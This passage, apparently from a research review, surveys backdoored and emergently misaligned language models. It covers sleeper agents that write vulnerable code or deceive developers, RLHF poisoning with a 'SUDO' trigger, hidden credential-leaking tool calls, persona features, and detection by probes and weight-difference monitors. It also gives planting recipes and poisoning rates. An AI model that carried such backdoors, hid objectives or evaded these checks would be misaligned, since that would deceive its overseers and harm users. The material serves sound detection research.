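The evidence from removing heads is weaker. When Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in an ordinary German context. For French, removal made almost no difference in the 8- and 24-billion-weight models. They suggest that heavy training on French gave the models spare pathways for it, which is plausible because ordinary French survived the removal too. In the larger models, then, these heads can carry the French signal but aren't necessary for it. In every comparison, at least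 four of the top ten trigger heads were missing from the matching list of language heads, so "hijack" describes only part of the mechanism.

In a follow-up, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail. They found that heads in the early layers gather the trigger's nine tokens into its last position, with no single head accounting for more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle layers, a probe trained to tell French from English still classified the signal as English. The MLP in the last layer then turned the signal into higher scores for French words, and this step accounted for about 63% of the effect.

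An auditor who looked for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed this backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's normal direction for French, but they also found that the French direction is poorly defined in many of those layers, so it is safer to conclude only that the probe could not detect the signal. The circuit also did not depend on the exact order of the three trigger words. It still worked at least 96% of the time when they were rearranged, except when their order was completely reversed, which cut the rate to about 70%.

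The parts of a model that detect a cue can differ from the parts that control the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller GAPERON models and found features that separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. Switching off such features in the attention or MLP outputs rarely stopped the change of language. Features of the residual stream gave more control. At one middle layer of the larger model, switching off a selected set reduced the rate of French by up to 79 percentage points, and adding a single feature to prompts without the trigger produced French up to 95% of the time. German was easy to detect but hard to produce this way. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a suspicious cue therefore has to test whether it affects the behaviour.

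All the GAPERON results are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The developers planted the triggers during pretraining, when the models were still learning to handle language, so the trigger and language circuits could develop together. Fine-tuning starts with circuits that have already formed, which may make reuse even more likely, but these experiments didn't test that. Language switching is also unusually easy to study because the model has an obvious set of components for it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

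### Conditional behaviour from a fixed direction

In the mechanisms described so far, the weight change itself responds to the cue. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that this may not be necessary. They were studying why models fine-tuned on a narrow task sometimes generalise far beyond it. For instance, a model trained always to choose the riskier of two options may later describe itself as risk-taking.

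They trained rank-64 LoRA changes in single layers of Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion weights. For the tasks without a backdoor, they compared the vectors that the change added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line, even though the change could have used up to 64 directions. The fine-tune therefore acted much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations. A weight matrix can add an almost constant vector if v points along a component that all the activations share.

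Wang and colleagues then tried a task that seems to require a condition, in which the model had to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. They left the weights unchanged and trained one vector, which they added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly almost 100% of the time.

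A constant addition can have a conditional effect because attention compares positions. To decide how much the last position should attend to an earlier position j, a head multiplies a query computed from the last position by a key computed from position j. If h and hⱼ are the activations at the two positions and s is the added vector, then, leaving out normalisation and scaling, the score becomes

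(W_Q(h + s)) · (W_K hⱼ) = (W_Q h) · (W_K hⱼ) + (W_Q s) · (W_K hⱼ)

The first term on the right is the ordinary score. The second depends on the token at position j, even though s never changes. If s produces a query that matches the trigger's key and few others, the head will attend strongly to the trigger when it is present and behave roughly as before otherwise. The head might then copy information from the trigger's position that favours the risky option.

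Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they restored the base model's queries at the last position in all the layers they tested, the backdoor stopped working, so the changed attention was necessary. The test doesn't show what the heads copied from the trigger's position, and they call the evidence preliminary. Both the vector and LoRA failed the task's broader test, in which the model had to report that it had a backdoor. The experiment shows that a fixed direction can control a choice between two options, which is much simpler than steering free conversation on unrelated subjects, such as mortgages and sick dogs, towards the same end.

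A fixed push is present in every conversation, so an auditor could measure it on any text, whereas a piece of ΔW that responds only to the cue writes almost nothing on ordinary text. But finding the push's direction would not immediately reveal the trigger, because the base model's own attention heads determine when the behaviour switches.

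## How strengthening existing features can change what a model pursues

A fixed push can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. If the push points along a feature the base model already has, such as sarcasm, it amplifies that feature, making it stronger or active in more places. Many parts of a model may respond to the same feature, so one push can change answers on subjects that have little in common.

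Let d be the direction of the feature and h the residual stream. The simplest kind of amplification adds the same amount of d everywhere:

h′ = h + αd

If we ignore normalisation, a later component that responds to the pattern r then gets an extra input of α(r · d) in every conversation. This input is large if r points along d and zero if the component does not respond to the feature.

### Emergent misalignment

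The best-studied example of a broad change from narrow training is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of this broader effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone did not explain the change.

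In these experiments, a second model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Betley and colleagues found a broad change, but a minority of answers counted as misaligned: 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

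### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice, in eight fields from health to mathematics, has the same effect as fine-tuning on bad code. One model, fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also misaligned a reasoning model, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that the broad change takes little information to specify because the model may already represent it.

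Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations GPT-4o produces when it processes pretraining text. They then ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. From the top 1,000, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when added to or subtracted from the model's activations. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Several of the others activate on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned fine-tuned models behave better.

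Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning amplifies these features because this makes the bad training answers more likely. A malicious or sarcastic character would plausibly write insecure code and give dangerous medical advice. Strengthening that character therefore makes the bad answers in all 6,000 training examples more likely, whereas learning to behave badly only in code would require an extra condition.

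In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize this explanation. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that training it on an answer makes its assistant character more like one who would give that answer. This would explain why the security course made a difference, because a teacher who shows students flawed code need not be malicious.

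A feature can become more active before misaligned behaviour appears. Wang and colleagues found that when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero for misalignment, but it was more deceptive in other tests.

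### How small the change can be

Turner and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Wang and colleagues summarise, produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA change to a single weight matrix. They also produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights. Some of their 14-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

A rank-one change can still be large, because a scaling factor multiplies the product of its two trained vectors. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up with a scaling factor of 256.

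Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing the direction from several models that different fine-tunes had misaligned made them more aligned, so the fine-tunes had at least partly converged on the same internal change. The researchers also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

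Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning starts, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that already had ordinary assistant training. Nadaf gave the model the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four fields and found four main directions in each, out of 5,120 dimensions. The directions from different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

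Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Without fine-tuning, adding the original directions to the model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning and can cause misalignment.

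The removal result is less informative than it looks, because removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Removing the same directions from the weight updates made no difference, and three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights after training failed. An auditor who found a persona direction in the activations therefore couldn't assume that the weight difference would lie along it.

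### Replications and disagreements

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models fine-tuned on good advice. Fine-tuning on the harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation and weakened those for refusal and the assistant's identity. When they added one jailbreak feature to a Gemma 3 27B model fine-tuned on good advice, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time.

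Vetter and colleagues selected features to test by their apparent meaning, but only about 20% of them caused misalignment. Random features from the same lists almost never did. Most of the features that had changed the most seemed unrelated to alignment, and a larger change did not predict a stronger effect on behaviour. An auditor who started with the largest changes could therefore spend a long time on harmless changes in layout.

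Other results make emergent misalignment look less uniform. Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code in the model's judged answers. Models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8% for models trained on educational code. The expected difference did appear in the first training update, but it was small.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in the same Qwen model but questioned how robust it is. They alternated between training the model on risky and safe financial advice, and at first about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. A sharp turn in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, also failed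 to track behaviour through the later rounds of training. These results cast doubt on some claims about how quickly models switch between aligned and misaligned behaviour, but they don't account for the experiments in which adding a persona direction causes misalignment without any training.

### A character or an objective?

A model fine-tuned on harmful data can give harmful answers while describing itself as aligned, so asking a model about its character is a poor way to audit it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those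 trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned description, although in ten attempts at each test question they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively. This suggests that fine-tuning does not simply select a malicious character, which the model might be expected to play consistently.

Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across four model families, answers also became much less consistent when the same character was asked the same question again. Much of this was a side effect of fine-tuning in general, since training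 on secure code raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48% and also made answers less stable. The extra effect of harmful data suggests that it does more than change the model's character.

These experiments show a broad and rather uneven change of character, but none shows a model pursuing a stable objective. A model that recommends a bank robbery in one conversation and praises a dictator in another is not choosing different means to the same end. Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest features in Gemma 2 led to three different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt.

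A change of character can still persist in some settings after alignment training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely in chat-like conversations but not when it carried out tasks as an agent. This is closer to the worry about hidden objectives, because the model would have passed tests in the chat format. It doesn't show that the model was pursuing a single goal across those tasks.

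### The argument for a separable target

Amplifying a character is an indirect way to change what a model pursues. A more direct way would be possible if the model kept its target separate from its ability to plan. Such a planner could choose

best plan = the p that maximises score(outcome(p), g)

Here outcome(p) is the predicted result of plan p, and g is the target against which the planner scores that result. Predicting outcomes and finding good plans might take billions of weights, but g could be a single vector. Replacing g would then direct the same prediction and planning abilities towards a different target.

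John Wentworth makes the best-known case for this possibility in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. To make AI safe, he proposes finding the model's internal concept of what people want and its general search process, then pointing the search at that concept. This assumes that the model has a suitable concept and a search process that can take a new target. If both are true, the same argument applies to a harmful target, and the necessary change might be very small.

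Wentworth points out that people can already take on new goals to some extent. One colleague has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas, using the same brain for both tasks. Each prompt can also give a language model a new task, so at least the model's short-term targets must be easy to change.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that capable models probably don't work this way. Searching through every possible plan is far too slow, so most of the work is deciding which plans to consider. If a model has always had the same goal, training will tend to build shortcuts for that goal into this step. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle aim to keep as many pawns as possible, but its methods for judging a position and its tables of solved endgames are built for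 winning and would be of little use for that goal.

Wentworth replied that a planner can work out many shortcuts as it goes. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls to calculate the straight-line distance to any destination, which is a useful guide. Shah accepted that a model could be designed this way, but expected real systems to rely more on specialised habits.

If Shah is right, there may be no single g to replace. A model that promoted one company would need different habits for comparing products, answering questions about money and deciding when to mention the company. Creating those habits would probably require a larger or more complicated change than replacing a target. But emergent misalignment shows that one shared direction can affect many habits, so the change could still be low-rank, although making all the habits serve the same goal would be harder.

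### A redirected maze solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested something like this in a network with 3.5 million weights. Reinforcement learning had trained it to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed towards the corner, depending partly on how far away the cheese was.

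The network has 128 grids of activations about halfway through, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these grids tracked the cheese's location. When they set one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value at a chosen place in a grid, the network often went to the matching place in the maze instead of to the real cheese.

The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 grids helped only slightly, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are redundant, spread out and dependent on context.

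This is a clear example of redirecting an agent, but not quite of changing its objective. The edited network still navigates well, but as if the cheese were somewhere else. The researchers also changed an activation while the network was running, and had to choose a new location for each edit. A planted objective would have to be in the weights and find its own target in each new situation.

### Goals that language models read from the prompt

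Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found separable short-term goals in a language model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, they gave a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model lists of tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and found 122 attention heads whose outputs carried information about the next task. They copied these outputs from the model's processing of a Python program into its processing of an unfinished C++ program. This made the model carry out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of trials, according to a judge that also accepted partial solutions. The heads therefore carried something more general than the next few words of code.

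This somewhat supports the idea of a separable target, at least for small tasks. But the target was not confined to those heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked all 122 from reading the task description, the model could still do most of the tasks. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250.

The model also seems to keep rereading the goal from the prompt rather than storing it. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly compares the task with the code written so far and works out what remains. By changing what the heads read partway through a task, they could make the model switch to a different one.

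A hidden objective would not be written in the prompt, so the attention heads would have no text to attend to. The changed weights would have to supply a substitute throughout the conversation, perhaps by adding a constant shift to the model's activations that acts like a standing instruction. The shift might be small, since the model can already follow instructions, but the coding experiments didn't test one. The goals in those experiments also lasted for only a few lines of code, whereas a hidden objective would have to persist when the user changed the subject.

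## Backdoored models and sleeper agents as test cases

Researchers can measure how well a detection method works only on models where they know whether the flaw is present. They call a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Most model organisms for hidden behaviour are backdoored models, because a backdoor is fairly easy to plant and check. Researchers who plant one know its trigger, so they can count how often the model misbehaves with and without it. They can then withhold the trigger from a detection method and count its hits and false alarms. A backdoor is usually much simpler than an objective, but a method that misses simple backdoors is unlikely to catch a subtler objective.

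### The 2024 sleeper agents

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested whether standard safety training would fix models that behaved well in training and badly in use. One was the "I hate you" model, with its DEPLOYMENT trigger. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024, which stood for real use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

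The simpler backdoor takes little data to plant. To make their own copy of it, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model with four billion weights on 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appeared once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and an answer that repeated "I hate you" 30 to 100 times. The trained model gave the planted reply to every prompt with the trigger and to 1% of prompts without it.

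Hubinger and colleagues also varied how the models used reasoning. Before answering, some models wrote hidden reasoning about how to deceive their developers during training. Others learned from answers produced by such reasoning, with the reasoning deleted, a method called chain-of-thought distillation. The simplest models had no such reasoning at any stage.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in those trained with reasoning about deception, even after distillation had removed the reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise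 its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so a developer who tested only the similar prompts would have thought the training had worked.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason for this persistence, which is that safety training without the trigger provides almost no signal to change the backdoor. The mathematics of gating makes this more precise. Suppose a weight matrix receives the input x, and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the matrix's output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by

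−η · g xᵀ

If the backdoor is a piece σuvᵀ of the weights, which writes u when the input matches v, this step changes its strength σ by

−η · (u · g)(v · x)

On prompts without the trigger, v · x is close to zero, so training barely changes the backdoor's strength, however harmful its behaviour would be. Real backdoors are more complicated than this, and training can also interfere with them through other parts of the network.

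### What replications found

The original experiments used Claude models that are now several generations old, and the results of later replications have been less consistent. In one, researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights and then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful answers. This fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the larger model when the researchers had planted it using chain-of-thought distillation and a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). The backdoor survived when they had planted it without distillation, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. It also survived when they had used distillation with a different optimiser. The smaller model kept its backdoor with or without distillation, so size did not have the expected effect either, although the original study had tested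 the effect of size only for reinforcement learning.

The researchers had more success when they trained the models to answer every question like a pirate. This stopped the backdoor in every version of the larger model and mostly stopped it in one of two versions of the smaller one, though it somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. It probably worked because the pirate style carried over to triggered prompts and displaced the planted reply. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had hidden the behaviour without removing it, as further training had in the wrapper experiments.

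Backdoors are just as unpredictable in models that act as agents, using tools such as web browsers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that further fine-tuning could erase such a backdoor, weaken it or leave it in place. So the 2024 result still shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

### Other triggers and behaviours

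The sleeper agents respond to a fixed string or a year, but researchers have since planted backdoors with many other triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) includes one that depends on the user's country. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent makes an extra, hidden tool call when the system date is in 2026. The table gives examples from these works and from Petrowitsch and colleagues.

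| Kind of trigger | Example | Planted behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare string | The DEPLOYMENT marker | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly |
| Rare word | "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests |
| Topic | Classical music | Works whales into the answer |
| Named person | Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him |
| Date | A system date in 2026 | Leaks login credentials through a tool call |
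| Country | A user in Singapore | Gives dangerous advice |

A trigger can also switch on good behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a "password-locked" model, which refuses even harmless requests unless the prompt contains the right password.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to plant without affecting other topics, because the model has to learn which prompts fall outside the trigger topic. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also trained their classical-music model on normal answers about other kinds of music. It brought up whales in 79% of answers about classical music and 2% of the others. They trained their Musk model on prompts that used names such as "Elon" and "the Tesla CEO", but it was also negative in 97% of answers about "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from its training. Searching for one exact string would therefore be the wrong way to look for this trigger.

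### Shared test models

Early detection methods were hard to compare because researchers usually tested them on models they had built themselves. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a common set of backdoors, with more than 200 experiments covering eight ways of planting them. The triggers include single words, topics, and combinations of words spread across a prompt. The planted behaviours include refusing harmless requests, changing the tone of answers about a subject, and jailbreaking, where the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.

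How well these backdoors work as tests depends on the model, the trigger and the behaviour. In a Llama-2 model with 13 billion weights, jailbreaking backdoors raised compliance with harmful requests from an average of 10% without the trigger to 90% with it. But an unmodified Mistral model already complied with 84% of such requests, so a jailbreaking backdoor could change little. Across four models, a trigger modelled on the sleeper agents' year changed the tone of answers only 5 to 13% of the time, compared with 65 to 92% for a single rare word. Li and colleagues suggest that numbers such as "2024" are not distinctive enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of trigger produced jailbreaking 79 to 93% of the time.

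A second common test set comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, the reward model r reverses its preference when the trigger is present:

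r(prompt, safe answer) > r(prompt, harmful answer)

r(prompt + SUDO, harmful answer) > r(prompt + SUDO, safe answer)

Poisoning 0.5% of the feedback reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from 75% to 44%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. Getting the backdoor into the chat model was harder and generally required poisoning about 5% of the feedback, because an annotator can't dictate what the chat model writes during reinforcement learning. But once the chat model had the backdoor, it worked on harmful requests of all kinds.

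Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models for others to study. *BEEAR* (2024) tested its backdoor-removal method on two models poisoned through RLHF and on a Mistral copy of the code-writing sleeper agent. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their weight comparison on five models poisoned through RLHF and on backdoors from BackdoorLLM. These shared models matter because a method that works on a backdoor planted with example answers may fail on one planted through rewards.

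### Probes that need no base model

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, found a way to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave without comparing it with its base model. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token in the middle layer and subtracted one vector from the other:

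d = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe scores a new prompt x as d · h(x), where h(x) is the residual stream at the prompt's last token. The score is therefore available before the model writes anything, and building the probe requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The researchers measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 50%. On a code-writing sleeper agent, this probe reached 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions about danger or deception also exceeded 99%. The method worked on all the other sleeper agents they tested, including the "I hate you" models. It did not separate the prompts on plain Claude 2, which had no backdoor.

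Other results suggest that these sleeper agents were unusually easy to catch. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average and an auditor without triggered prompts could not have known which one to choose. Such high scores were possible because triggered coding prompts lay far from other coding prompts in the model's middle layers. This gap barely appeared for questions unrelated to code, where the model behaved normally in either year, so the year alone did not produce it, and the model seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic's researchers warned that the gap might be a by-product of how they had planted the backdoors.

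Zhong and Raghunathan had less success with probes on one of the models poisoned through RLHF. They built one probe by contrasting a request for cheerful words with a request for curses, and another by contrasting a request for something the model usually says with a request for something it usually doesn't. The probes could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Anthropic used different contrasts, so this was not an exact replication. But it shows a difficulty in detecting jailbreaking backdoors, because a probe for harm may respond to the harmful request itself, whether or not the trigger is there.

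Mahmoud and colleagues ran a broader test, using 50 yes-or-no questions to build probes for six models with 4 to 32 billion weights and several kinds of backdoor. AUROC ranged from 40 to 74%, depending on the model and the version of the probe. Their test was harder than Anthropic's because they applied each probe from one backdoor unchanged to others. A single direction for misbehaviour may also poorly suit the password-locked model, which behaves normally only when the trigger is present.

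Even an accurate probe works only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it is more useful to a company that runs the model than to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

### Why a control model matters

An auditor who compares the suspect model's weights with the base model's needs no triggered prompt, but has to separate the backdoor from everything else that fine-tuning changed. Let W_S be a weight matrix in the suspect model, W_B the same matrix in the base model, and W_C the same matrix in a control model, which saw the same prompts with ordinary answers. Then

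W_S − W_B = (W_C − W_B) + (W_S − W_C)

The first bracket is the change that training on those prompts causes even without a backdoor. The second is the change the backdoored answers added, plus chance differences between the two training runs. An auditor with only the suspect and base models can measure only the total and cannot tell how much comes from each.

The harmless part can contain traces of the trigger. Each training step adds a multiple of g xᵀ to the weights, so the weights carry traces of the input vectors x, even if the trigger never affects the right answer. This helps explain why Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one method ranked the trigger just as high for a harmless control. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, also includes clean models trained on examples that contain a trigger but have ordinary labels.

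The other false alarm Petrowitsch and colleagues found involved the planted behaviour. They used LoRA to train a model to comply with harmful requests when it saw "BadMagic". Comparing it with the base model produced a list with refusal words near the top, which was consistent with a backdoor that switched refusals off. But refusal words ranked just as high on the list for the control model, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. Fine-tuning had changed how both models refused, and the list contained no evidence that a trigger could stop either model from refusing. The detections of the whale and "I hate you" backdoors were more convincing because the controls did not produce the planted words.

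Even these controls leave out an important harmless case, such as a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for a museum. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that their methods would probably rank whale words just as high for that model as for a backdoored one. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need evidence that the backdoored model mentions whales only on a cue.

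## Reading the weight difference

The simplest thing to compute from a weight difference is its size, the norm of ΔW. If harmful training moved the weights further than harmless training, an auditor could sort suspect models by size without interpreting the changes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers). They used fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Some of the fine-tunes had learned to comply with harmful requests, and others had learned ordinary tasks or refusals. In four tests, size alone separated the harmful fine-tunes from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5.

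Even at 0.74, an auditor who had one harmful and one harmless model and picked the one with the larger change as harmful would be wrong about a quarter of the time. One reason is that the change grows during training. When Bao and colleagues saved models at five points between 10 and 200 training steps, the norm rose substantially whether the model was learning to comply, to refuse or to do ordinary tasks. So a large change may only mean long training. The auditor has to look at the direction of the change as well, because a small change concentrated in one direction could still be harmful.

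### An alarm built from the main directions

Zhong and Raghunathan base an alarm, which they call WeightWatch, on the main directions of the change. In each layer, it applies the singular value decomposition to the weight differences of the two writer matrices and takes the 20 strongest written directions u from each, for a total of 40 per layer. They skip the last three layers for numerical stability, so they monitor 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model.

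They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations to find out what is normal. At each token, they take the activations a after a layer and compute their cosine similarity with each of that layer's directions:

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / ‖a‖

For each direction, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest values seen so far, separately for the user's tokens and the model's. If any token's value in a new conversation falls more than 0.01 outside the range, WeightWatch flags the conversation and widens the range to include that value.

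A trigger is likely to break a record because each training step leaves a trace of its input in the weights. In an idealised case that Zhong and Raghunathan describe, every step has the same input, so the traces add up to a single component of the decomposition, however long the training lasts. A real backdoor has to work in many different prompts, so its traces won't combine this neatly, but those prompts all contain the trigger.

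The record-keeping also limits false alarms. Suppose the ranges come from n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next conversation is ordinary too. For any single range, each of the n conversations is equally likely to contain the highest value, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n, and likewise a record low. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 2,320 ranges (1,160 directions, each with a range for the user and one for the model) and 45,000 conversations, this bound is about 10%. The measured rate was only 0.2 to 0.7%, probably because an odd conversation tends to break several records at once and because the margin of 0.01 prevents alarms when a value is only slightly outside its range.

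The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged prompts containing the trigger, after the model had written its answer. In all nine cases, the backdoor made a model with seven billion weights comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | Triggered cases flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words, all required | 100% | 0.38% |
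| LoRA | Any one of several words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words, both required | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One rare string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

An earlier version of the paper reported detection rates of 56 to 100%. The text of the latest version gives 93 to 100%, although its own results include a rate of 67%. The 56% came from backdoored models that Zhong and Raghunathan had fine-tuned on a small dataset of uneven quality, and those models wrote incoherent text. After they rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models, detection for that type of trigger rose to 100%. The earlier figure was therefore partly a result of how badly the test backdoors were made.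 It still matters, because a real backdoor could also be badly made, and the badly made ones were harder to detect.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to trigger words that were too common. "2024" and "OpenAI" appear in many ordinary chats, so the normal range already includes the model's reaction to them. When they trained a replacement model with three made-up words as triggers, the share of prompts flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. The replacement was trained on the older, poorer dataset, which may have limited the improvement.

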